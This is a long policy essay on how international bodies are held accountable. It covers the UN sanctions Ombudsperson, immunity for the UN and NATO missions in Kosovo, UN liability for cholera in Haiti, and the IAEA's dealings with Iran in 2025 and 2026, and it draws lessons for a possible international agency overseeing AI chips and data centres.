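The Ombudsperson cannot order a government to hand over anything. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, plus one for a particular case. A government that shares secret material also decides how much of it the petitioner may see. Some share very little. In two cases completed between April and September 2024, seven governments did not answer the Ombudsperson. Some of the governments that had proposed a name for the list gave only their opinion on whether it should stay there.

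The 60-day rule gives governments some incentive to cooperate. The Ombudsperson relies only on information gathered during the petition and makes no assumptions about what the committee saw when it listed the person, so a government that wants to keep someone on the list weakens its case by withholding information. But a government may already have decided that protecting an informant matters more, in which case a dangerous person may come off the list.

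Since June 2024, petitioners have been entitled to a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report, whether they win or lose. In the cases completed up to March 2025, they received it only after the committee had decided. They can answer the Ombudsperson's questions during the investigation, but they cannot correct a mistake in the report before the committee acts on it.

The Ombudsperson also lacks a judge's job security. Malanjum had no deputy and worked on a consultant's contract whose length depended on the UN's budget. In the UN Security Council report of March 2025, he said that the UN's cash shortage had forced him to postpone an interview with a petitioner until money became available, and that slow translations had delayed decisions. Governments can therefore weaken the Ombudsperson by paying their UN dues late.

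The post has also been vacant, and two petitions arrived while nobody held it (UN Security Council, 2018). Malanjum could have served until February 2027, but in March 2025 he resigned with effect from 1 October. The Council has extended the office's mandate to June 2027, according to *S/RES/2734*, a page by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The committee had no chair in early February 2026, so the Council's president had to forward the *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (UN Security Council, 2026) on its behalf.

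### The lists without an Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. The Council moved the Taliban to a separate list in 2011, and people on it have no access to the office. Abdul-Haq Wassiq, a former Taliban deputy minister for intelligence, has been under sanctions since January 2001. He was still listed in July 2026, when the committee for that list updated his passport details, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Sanctions Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1988 (2011) Amends Five* (2026). The Ombudsperson also doesn't cover the Council's lists for particular countries, such as Libya, North Korea and South Sudan. People on these lists can petition the focal point, which gained wider powers to gather information in 2024, but it cannot make recommendations that take effect automatically if the committee doesn't reject them.

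One reason for the difference is that governments use some of these lists to bargain. They may offer to take a minister off a list in exchange for a ceasefire, which would be harder if an independent official could do so first. The Council also bargains over names on the list that the Ombudsperson does cover. *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, a page from Malta's sanctions authority, reports that the Council removed Syria's new president and interior minister by resolution in 2025, and that delegates welcomed the help to Syria's economy. The removal was probably sensible, but it depended on the two men's new importance, which an ordinary petitioner lacks.

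### A blacklist of firms, researchers and computing sites

An agency that controlled a dangerous technology might want to ban a firm from buying advanced chips, a researcher from working in the field or a data centre from operating. In most of these cases it could hold a hearing first. A data centre cannot move, and a researcher given two weeks' notice could do little to evade a ban except leave for a country outside the agreement. Acting without warning makes sense for model files and bank accounts, because someone can copy a trained AI model to another country almost as quickly as they can move money.

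The agency could also have better evidence than the sanctions committee, which has no inspectors. The agency's inspectors would collect some evidence themselves and could show it to a tribunal. When a listing depended on a government's intelligence, it could expire after, say, 90 days unless that government let the tribunal examine the material. Some guilty firms would come off the list because a government preferred to protect its source, but the inspectors would have had those 90 days to look for evidence of their own.

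The target needs someone to challenge the secret part of the case. British and Canadian courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue on the person's behalf. They normally cannot discuss that evidence with the client, so they may never learn that the client was in hospital on the day of an alleged meeting. They can still notice that two reports rely on the same informant, or that a translation is wrong. The agency would have to pay them, because some targets, such as a researcher the agency has just barred from working, may be unable to.

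National and regional courts would be harder to deal with. A Dutch company makes the machines that manufacturers need for the most advanced chips, so an EU judgment that let it supply a blacklisted firm could defeat the ban. American and Chinese judges could protect firms in their own countries. The treaty could require all these courts to defer to the agency's tribunal, but European judges might refuse unless the tribunal was a real court. The European Court of Justice held in 2013 that the UN's procedures did not guarantee effective judicial protection, even with the Ombudsperson and the 60-day rule in place.

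The tribunal would need the power to annul a listing, and it could treat people and sites differently while it considered a case. Letting a researcher keep working for two months would usually add little danger, even if the accusation proved correct. Reopening a site suspected of training a forbidden AI system could be disastrous, so the site might have to stay shut until the tribunal ruled. If the agency was wrong, it should then compensate the owner. An idle data centre loses a great deal of money, so member states that shared the cost of compensation would have a reason to ask about the evidence before voting to close one.

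## Who answers for harm done by international forces: Kosovo and Haiti

Yassin Kadi could sue over the European regulation that froze his money, but people injured or detained by an international force often have no such law to challenge. The UN governed Kosovo from 1999 alongside a NATO-led force, and UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010. In both places, victims spent years looking for someone to hold responsible.

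### Power and immunity in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999 to stop Serbian forces' campaign against Kosovo's Albanian majority. When those forces withdrew, Security Council Resolution 1244 provided for a civilian administration, the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK), and a NATO-led military force, the Kosovo Force (KFOR). Neither could give orders to the other.

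A Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General headed UNMIK, the UN mission that governed Kosovo. Bernard Kouchner held the post in July 1999, when he signed *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999). The regulation gave the Special Representative all legislative and executive authority in Kosovo, including the administration of the courts, and the power to appoint and remove judges. It required everyone in public office to observe international human rights standards, but it gave no court the power to hold UNMIK to them.

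A year later Kouchner signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/47* (2000), which he backdated to the start of the mission.

| Who had immunity | What it covered | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|
| KFOR and UNMIK as organisations | Any legal process | The regulation names nobody |
| KFOR's foreign personnel | Any act, in Kosovo's courts | The commander of their national contingent |
| The Special Representative and other senior officials | Any civil or criminal act, in local courts | The UN Secretary-General |
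| Other UNMIK staff | Official acts | The UN Secretary-General |

Kouchner therefore protected his own office as well. The regulation provided for commissions to hear claims for injury, death and damaged property, but left their procedures to be set later. It also excluded any harm arising from "operational necessity", a term it did not define.

Missions are usually given immunity to protect them from hostile local judges. That justification was weak in Kosovo because UNMIK could dismiss the judges, but this power would have made them a poor check on UNMIK even without the immunity. People with complaints turned to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against the states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights.

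### A cluster bomb and a detention

In *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered two complaints together. On 11 March 2000, eight boys playing in the hills near Mitrovica found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One boy threw a bomb into the air, and it killed Gadaf Behrami and blinded his brother. French troops led KFOR in that sector. A French officer accepted that KFOR had known about the bombs for months but had not made them a high priority. Gadaf's father complained to the French claims office, which replied that mine clearance had been the UN's job since July 1999. The UN told the judges that its staff could not clear bombs whose location KFOR had not given them.

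The other complaint came from Ruzhdi Saramati, whom UNMIK police had arrested in April 2001 on suspicion of attempted murder. Kosovo's Supreme Court released him in June. In July the police phoned and asked him to collect his belongings. When he arrived, they arrested him again on the orders of KFOR's Norwegian commander. KFOR said he was involved with armed groups near the Macedonian border. It held him for more than six months, while the trial court told his lawyers that only KFOR could release him.

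Behrami sued France, and Saramati sued France and Norway, whose officers had commanded KFOR while it held him. (He withdrew his case against Germany.) The judges first had to decide whose acts these were. They found that supervising mine clearance was UNMIK's responsibility and that UNMIK was part of the UN. KFOR was harder, because NATO ran it. The judges asked whether the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. They decided that it had, for five reasons:

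- The UN Charter allowed the Council to delegate to states and organisations.
- This particular power was one it could delegate.
- It had done so expressly and in advance.
- The resolution set adequate limits.
- KFOR had to report to the Council.

Saramati's detention was therefore, in law, an act of the UN. The UN has never signed the European Convention, so the court could not hear a case against it.

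The claimants still hoped to hold the states that had supplied the troops responsible. The European Court of Human Rights refused to review what states did on such missions, because doing so would interfere with the UN's main task of keeping the peace. It also refused to review a state's decision to contribute troops or a permanent member's vote for the mission. The court declared the whole case inadmissible, so it never decided whether anyone's rights had been violated.

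The test for control was very easy to pass. Four of the five reasons concern the legal form of the delegation, and the fifth is a duty to send reports. None shows that the Council could have freed Saramati or had the hillside cleared. The Council could not easily have ended KFOR's mandate either, because any permanent member could veto that, including France, one of the states Saramati was suing. The judges noticed the veto but did not think it decisive.

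The European Court of Human Rights soon applied the same reasoning to more ordinary disputes. It also rejected a landowner's complaint that Greek soldiers in KFOR had occupied his land since 1999 without paying.

### Al-Jedda and the limits of a UN mandate

British forces held Hilal Al-Jedda without trial in a military prison in Basra, Iraq, from October 2004 to December 2007. They believed he had taken part in attacks on coalition troops. The British government argued that the detention was the UN's act, because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force in Iraq. Judged by the Council's resolutions, this argument was at least as good as France's, since the Council had set dates for reviewing the force's mandate and required quarterly reports, whereas KFOR's mandate continued until the Council decided otherwise.

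The Strasbourg judges rejected the argument in July 2011. According to the judgment (available on BAILII), the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq before the Council authorised any force, and the later resolutions did not change who commanded the troops. A British officer had decided to hold Al-Jedda in a prison that only British forces controlled. UN officials had repeatedly objected to internment in Iraq, which made it hard to see his detention as an act of the UN. The judges found that Britain had violated his right to liberty and awarded him €25,000.

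After *Al-Jedda*, a state cannot escape liability just by obtaining UN authorisation for an operation it already commands. It is less clear how much of the court's earlier Kosovo decision survives. The judges did not overrule it, but distinguished Kosovo because the Council had created the force there from the start. They also asked whether the UN had "effective control", meaning control over the conduct itself. *Al-Jedda v United Kingdom*, a 2016 commentary on the case, describes an apparent move towards that stricter test. Messineo (2012) calls the distinction from Kosovo problematic and asks whether the court had in fact overruled itself.

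Human rights groups that intervened in the case argued that the UN and a state can both be responsible for the same act. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted this in 2013, when it held the Netherlands liable for the deaths of three men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995. Shared responsibility removes much of the incentive for a state and an international body to blame each other, but it helps only people who can sue in the courts of the state that contributed the troops.

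### A panel that could only advise

By 2004 the Council of Europe, which oversees the Strasbourg court, was pressing the UN to let someone review UNMIK. The Human Rights Advisory Panel's final report (2016) recounts that officials considered three options: giving the Strasbourg court jurisdiction over Kosovo, creating a separate human rights court for Kosovo, or setting up a committee to give non-binding advice. UNMIK and the UN's lawyers in New York chose the committee. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which ran part of UNMIK, objected that a body without binding powers would put UNMIK above the law.

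UNMIK created the Human Rights Advisory Panel in March 2006, and it first met in November 2007. The panel could examine complaints against UNMIK but not against KFOR. In 2009 it planned a public hearing on the deaths of two demonstrators whom Romanian police serving with UNMIK had killed with rubber bullets in Pristina. UNMIK then changed the rules to restrict public hearings, set a deadline of 31 March 2010 for complaints, and exclude anyone who might be able to use the UN's internal claims process.

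The panel closed 527 cases. It decided the last 88 between January 2015 and May 2016 and found violations in 83 of them, according to IntelliNews' *Human rights panel slams violations by UN mission in Kosovo*. Many concerned UNMIK's failure to investigate abductions and killings properly. Because many of the last cases were of the same kind, this high rate is a poor guide to how often UNMIK broke the rules in general.

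One of the panel's last cases concerned Roma and related minorities who had fled their homes in 1999. UNMIK housed them in camps in northern Mitrovica, near the Trepča mining and smelting complex, a known source of lead pollution. Lead damages children's brains, often permanently. UNMIK had evidence of dangerous lead levels by late 2000, but the last camp did not close until 2010.

The UN's procedures also sent the families from one process to another and back. In 2010 the panel turned their complaint away because they could still use the UN's internal claims process. In 2011 the UN rejected their claims there because it said they amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. The panel then took the case back. In an opinion published in 2016, it found that UNMIK had violated the rights of the 138 complainants, including their right to life, and recommended an apology and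 compensation.

UNMIK (2016) responded that its head, Zahir Tanin, regretted "the adverse health conditions suffered" in the camps and had passed the compensation claims to headquarters, but it did not accept responsibility. Independent experts appointed by the UN's Human Rights Council publicly urged the UN to pay (UN News, *Rights experts urge UN to compensate displaced Roma poisoned in camps*, 2016). In 2017 Secretary-General António Guterres announced a trust fund for projects to help the affected communities, but it depended on voluntary contributions and received almost nothing.

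The Human Rights Advisory Panel's *Annual report 2010* described early signs that UNMIK took the panel's recommendations seriously. In its *Annual report 2014*, the panel complained that the UN still refused financial compensation in every case where the panel had found a violation. Its last annual report, quoted by Prishtina Insight, concluded that the process had "obtained no redress for the complainants". The panel apologised to them for its part in "this sham", according to Romea.cz's *UN internal human rights oversight body says it failed*.

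Tanin, by contrast, used UNMIK's *SRSG's statement to the press* to thank the panel for its work. The panel left a detailed public account of what UNMIK had done, and grieving families may value an official finding that nobody had properly investigated their cases. But the UN could ignore the panel with almost no consequences. UNMIK's head could defeat its recommendations by doing nothing, whereas the Ombudsperson for the terrorism list, who also only makes recommendations, sees them take effect unless governments act to stop them.

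### Cholera in Haiti

Haiti had no recorded cholera outbreak for at least a century before October 2010. That month a new battalion of UN peacekeepers arrived from Nepal, where cholera was circulating, and moved into a camp beside a tributary of the Artibonite, Haiti's longest river. The first people to fall ill with cholera lived just downstream of the camp.

Renaud Piarroux, a French epidemiologist whom the Haitian government had asked for help, traced the outbreak to the stream by the camp. In May 2011, four experts appointed by the UN reported that the bacteria resembled South Asian strains, that human waste had contaminated the stream, and that the camp's plumbing and waste disposal could not reliably prevent this. They blamed no particular group for the outbreak, attributing it to a "confluence of circumstances" that included Haiti's poor water and sanitation. Later that year, Rene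 Hendriksen and colleagues compared whole genomes and reported in *mBio* that some samples from Nepal differed from Haitian ones by only one or two letters of DNA.

In 2013 the UN's own experts wrote that the peacekeepers were the most likely source of the outbreak. A few scientists suggested instead that unusual weather had allowed bacteria already in Haiti's waters to multiply, but that explanation fits poorly with the genetic match and with an outbreak that began beside one camp.

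By early 2019 Haiti had counted about 820,000 cholera cases and 9,792 deaths. The true toll was probably higher, because many people fell ill far from any clinic.

### The claims and the court

The UN's 2004 agreement with Haiti provided for a standing claims commission, but nobody had set one up by November 2011, when Haitian and American lawyers filed claims with the UN for about 5,000 victims. They asked for $100,000 for each death, $50,000 for each illness, clean water and a public apology.

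The UN based its February 2013 answer on a 1946 treaty, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. The treaty gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN waives it, but it also requires the UN to provide some way of settling disputes "of a private law character". The UN said the cholera claims did not qualify as such disputes because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. It had rejected the Roma families' claims on similar grounds.

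This is hard to defend. People poisoned by sewage that a factory let into a river would have an ordinary private claim in most legal systems. The UN regularly pays people whom its vehicles injure, even though sending the vehicles is also part of a political mission. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, told the General Assembly in 2016 that the UN's legal position was "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating".

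Victims sued in New York in October 2013, in *Georges v. United Nations*. They argued that the treaty gave the UN immunity in return for offering a settlement procedure, so the UN lost its immunity when it refused to offer one. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2015, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal on 18 August 2016. The judges read the treaty literally. Its only exception to immunity is an express waiver, and it does not make immunity conditional on the UN meeting its duty to settle claims. The Strasbourg court had reached a similar result in 2013, in a case brought by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica who had tried to sue the UN in the Netherlands.

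The UN could therefore break its duty to settle claims without losing the immunity that went with it. Haiti's government might have been able to enforce the duty, because the treaty lets a dispute between the UN and a member go to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both must accept. The government never tried, and it had good reason to avoid a legal dispute because it relied on the UN for security and aid.

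The UN changed its position while the appeal was pending. This suggests that publicity and Alston's criticism mattered more than the lawsuit, although the lawsuit helped create the publicity. In August 2016 a spokesman acknowledged that the UN needed to do much more about its part in the outbreak. On 1 December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told Haitians that the UN was "profoundly sorry" for its role, but he still did not accept legal liability.

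Ban also announced a two-year plan costing about $400 million, half to fight cholera and improve sanitation and half to help the people cholera had hurt most. Governments would contribute voluntarily. By spring 2020 the UN had raised about 5 per cent of the total, according to a group of its own human rights experts, and it had spent the limited money for victims on community projects instead of payments to families.

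### Why missions have immunity

If a mission had no immunity, a host government that wanted it to leave could use its courts to arrest the commander, seize the vehicles or order patrols to stop, without openly breaking its agreement with the UN. An international inspectorate would face the same danger in any country that had something to hide. Governments might also refuse to lend troops who could end up in a foreign prison. In *Al-Jedda*, Britain made a different argument, that states could be deterred from contributing to forces the Security Council had authorised if they were held responsible under the European Convention for what their soldiers did.

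Large damages could stop a mission as well. If every Haitian who caught cholera had received what the lawyers asked for, the bill would have been about $42 billion, more than five times the UN's annual spending on peacekeeping at the time. Member states would have had to pay it, and some might have closed other missions, leaving people there without protection.

The risk of arrests and seizures is a strong argument for immunity, but it does not justify refusing compensation. A payment two years later does not interfere with a mission the way a court order to stop a patrol does. The UN could keep full immunity from arrest, seizure and injunctions and still let an independent tribunal order it to pay. The size of the bill is a reason to limit payments, which the General Assembly had already done in 1998 by capping them at $50,000 per person for injury or death caused by peacekeeping. At that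 rate, Haiti's recorded cholera deaths would have cost about $490 million, not much more than the UN later promised voluntarily.

Liability might also have prevented the epidemic, because an organisation that expects to pay for an outbreak has a financial reason to prevent one. Treating the soldiers with antibiotics before they left Nepal, or building proper latrines, would have cost very little.

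### Tribunals, waivers and insurance

A claims commission like the one the UN promised Haiti would address much of the concern on both sides. The UN would appoint one member, the host government another, and the two would agree on a chair, so neither could control the result. The UN has promised such commissions in its agreements for decades but has never set one up. Instead, its staff decide claims through internal review boards. A better treaty would create the commission before any troops arrived and let injured people apply directly. It would also let the commission decide which claims it could hear, because the UN defeated both the Roma and the Haitian claims by making that decision itself.

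The UN has settled a large group of claims before. In 1965 it paid Belgium $1.5 million for harm that UN troops had done to Belgians in the Congo. Belgium negotiated for its citizens, but Congolese victims had no comparably powerful government to negotiate for them.

Waivers are more useful for crimes by individuals. UNMIK's regulation required the Secretary-General to waive staff immunity when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the mission, but the Secretary-General decided whether those conditions were met. An independent panel could decide instead. Soldiers are harder to hold accountable because their own governments keep the right to try them and may not use it. In 2007 the UN sent home more than 100 Sri Lankan peacekeepers after an investigation into the sexual abuse of children in Haiti. The Associated Press reported ten years later that none had gone to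 prison. A treaty could require states that contribute troops to prosecute within a fixed time or let an international court do so.

Suing the contributing state for damages is less attractive as a general solution because many of the largest contributors of UN troops are poor countries. Under this approach, Nepal might have owed Haiti hundreds of millions of dollars.

Insurance would spread the cost. A commercial insurer could demand better latrines before covering a camp, an influence over the mission that Haitians never had. Few insurers would offer unlimited cover for an epidemic, so member states would have to guarantee the largest losses. A 1 per cent levy on an $8 billion peacekeeping budget would raise $80 million a year, or Ban's $400 million in five years. Unlike donations to a voluntary fund, this money would be available before anyone had to ask for it.

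These arrangements work best for accidents. A body that used force against dangerous technology would do some of its worst harm through deliberate attacks, for example by bombing a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a forbidden system. It could call almost any such strike an operational necessity, which under rules like those in Kosovo would bar the families of technicians killed there from compensation. The exception makes some sense when soldiers must damage a road to defend a town, but even then the body could pay the road's owner without admitting fault. After a strike on a mistaken target, a tribunal would also need to see the intelligence behind the order. Otherwise it would have to take the body's word that the strike was necessary.

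## The International Atomic Energy Agency and Iran, 2025 and 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in Vienna in 1957, has inspectors but no armed force of its own. People who want an international agency for AI often use it as a model. In June 2025, and again from February 2026, Israel and the United States, both members of the agency, bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including plants that its inspectors had been visiting almost daily. By December 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the plants bombed in 2025.

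### Powers to inspect and report

Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and plants, and inspectors check the declaration. According to the IAEA, 191 states had such agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. A state can refuse particular inspectors, and Iran has done so.

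The director-general reports problems to the agency's Board of Governors, its executive council of 35 states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Even without proof that material has gone to weapons, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that none has. The Board may cut off the agency's technical help. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's privileges by a two-thirds vote. But only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force.

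A state can take most disputes about its safeguards agreement to arbitration, but the standard agreement excludes disputes over a finding by the Board that it cannot rule out diversion. The state therefore has no independent tribunal in which to contest one of the findings most likely to bring sanctions.

### Seats on the Board and two classes of state

Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any region those ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France always hold five of them. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with a quota for each region, so most countries take turns. No member has a veto, and most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast.

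The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the same five countries keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In return, they promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site* reports that Israel has a limited agreement with the agency, under which inspectors monitor its Soreq research centre but cannot enter Dimona, the site that outsiders believe supplies its undeclared weapons programme. Iran accepted much stricter duties when it joined, and other countries' exemptions do not cancel them. But those exemptions make it harder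 to persuade Iranians that the rules are impartial, because Israel and the United States, which both bombed Iran, have weapons that the treaty forbids Iran to build.

### Rules on secrets

The agency's Statute forbids its staff to take instructions from governments or disclose confidential information. The standard safeguards agreement also bars the agency from sharing what it learns with any other state, except for information the Board needs about how the agreement is working. The agency circulates its confidential reports on Iran to member states, including Israel.

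Governments can also give the agency information, including intelligence, and the Statute asks members to supply whatever they think would be helpful. The agency calls this third-party information and is supposed to check it against its own samples, satellite images and published material before relying on it. The agency doesn't normally name the supplier, and the accused state may never see the original document.

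### From censure to war

In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the director-general, for a comprehensive report on Iran, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. A summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists three places where Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities. The agency judged that the three places had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance.

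Israel began bombing Iran the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency stopped inspecting when Israel's attack began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. By then inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites.

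In February 2026 Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification. Two days after the 26 February session, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped again. Heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement. On 17 June Pezeshkian and President Trump signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision as part of a final deal. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's November report.

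| Date of Board vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stock | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded full information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

China and Russia voted against all four resolutions. In September one other member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. The chemical weapons agency's council requires the votes of two thirds of all its members. Under that rule the Board would have needed 24 votes, and all four resolutions would have failed, the last by one vote.

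The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the referral is unlikely to lead to action because China and Russia reject it and can veto any Security Council resolution. When the Board last referred Iran, in 2006, both countries voted in favour, and the Council later imposed sanctions.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which suspended those sanctions, contained a way around the veto. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the UN sanctions returned on 28 September. China and Russia deny that this was legally valid. The procedure, which could only restore old sanctions, has since expired.

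### What inspectors can no longer check

The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At that level, about 60 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, which is a short technical step from 60 per cent.

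The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten. Grossi also told the Associated Press that the stock was enough for ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had one. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month.

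The agency now cannot say how much of this uranium remains, where it is or whether Iran is enriching more. Commercial satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored some of it. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Since the second war began, inspectors have been able to visit only those at the Bushehr power station, where the working reactor runs on Russian fuel.

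Some of these gaps predate the bombing by more than four years. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying its additional protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The agency therefore had no current count of the centrifuges Iran could install at a hidden plant.

In November 2026 Grossi again reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, which does not mean the agency found that it had.

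### Did the agency's report prepare the attack?

Iran objected to Grossi's report on 3 June 2025, ten days before the bombing began. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iranian diplomats wrote that the report's main conclusions came entirely from Israel, a "staunch enemy" that had sabotaged Iranian plants and killed Iranian scientists. They called some of the documents forged and complained that the agency had made new allegations, including one about neutron sources for weapons, without discussing them with Iran first. They also said the Board had closed the older questions in 2015.

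Besides the Israeli documents, the agency had uranium particles that inspectors had found at Varamin and Turquzabad, two of the three places. Iran did not deny the finding but blamed sabotage, and it has published no convincing evidence of that. Other parts of the case were weaker. By Iran's account, the agency relied on a single poor satellite image to conclude that containers had moved from Varamin to Turquzabad, and on photographs from a third party for a fourth site. Outsiders cannot judge these items without seeing the originals. Iran's complaint about new allegations resembles Yassin Kadi's, though inspectors had been asking Iran about these sites for years. Grossi replied in October 2026 that the recent resolutions dealt with undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020, not with the questions closed in 2015.

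Araghchi has pointed out that the attack came less than 24 hours after the Board's vote and accused the agency of giving the attack political cover, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The second attack came the day after a confidential agency report reached member states.

The timing is weak evidence that the agency's findings caused the attacks. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in June 2025 that he had ordered preparations the previous November, months before Grossi finished his report. By late February 2026 the United States had already gathered a large fleet in the region. Grossi's May report also stated that the agency had no credible indications of a current undeclared programme like the earlier one. He told the Board on 9 June that a diplomatic solution was the only way forward (IAEA, 2025) and, after the attack began,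 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked.

Araghchi's charge of political cover is more plausible if he means how governments used the report. Almost two weeks before the vote, the Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) described how the United States, Britain, France and Germany planned to use it to have the Board declare Iran in violation. The Board's finding then made an attack easier to defend in public, whatever Grossi intended. If he had delayed or softened the report, he would have let fear of a war determine the agency's findings.

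Iran also says Grossi never condemned the attackers. He did cite General Conference resolutions that call attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter, but Iran wants him to explicitly condemn the United States and Israel. Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General, which the United States can veto, gives him a reason to avoid condemning them. There is no public evidence that his candidacy affected his reports.

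### Did information reach Iran's enemies?

Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2026 that Grossi had become an enemy and was "relaying information" to Iran's other enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) gave no evidence for the charge and noted that the agency did not immediately respond. In September, IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) reported an official claim that earlier leaks from the agency had helped saboteurs. In June 2025, an Iranian outlet published documents that it said came from Israel, and Iranians used them to accuse Grossi of working with Israel. According to JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, the documents did not appear to contain concrete evidence, though JNS is strongly pro-Israel.

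Nobody has publicly produced a document or witness showing that Grossi or the inspectors passed secrets to Israel or the United States. In the UNSCOM case in Iraq, by contrast, American officials admitted part of the spying.

Both countries received a good deal of information without anyone breaking a rule because, as members, they receive the agency's reports on Iran. In November 2025 the Board, with the United States voting in favour, asked that these reports include the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. Confidential reports also leak routinely. Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg described the report of 13 November 2026 on the day the agency circulated it.

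This probably made little difference to the strikes of June 2025, because the main enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for years. It would matter much more now. If inspectors found the missing uranium enriched to 60 per cent and reported its location, as the Board has asked, two countries that have bombed Iran would learn where to strike.

In May 2025 the agency told members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. This is the only recent breach that the agency has publicly asserted. Iran called the accusation slanderous. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the documents included questions inspectors planned to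 ask. The agency has not published its evidence. If the accusation is correct, other intelligence services could presumably have obtained the agency's files too.

In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff. Iran argued that this could tempt inspectors to spy, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi answered that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. There is no sign that an inspector has tried to claim the reward. But the United States, a Board member, was offering money for the kind of information that inspectors must keep secret, and the agency had no way to penalize it.

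### A model for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Proposals for a body like the agency are common among them, and OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023. Critics object that AI has many uses, that private firms build it and that it is harder to detect than a nuclear plant. Some also object that if a club of advanced countries restricted everyone else, it would repeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of states into two classes.

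In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) assessed the agency's safeguards system on six measures and rated its accountability "strong". Inspections supply information, the Board can debate it and the Security Council can impose sanctions, though Rost concedes that consequences for Iran took decades. Rost also acknowledges that these ratings are one author's judgements.

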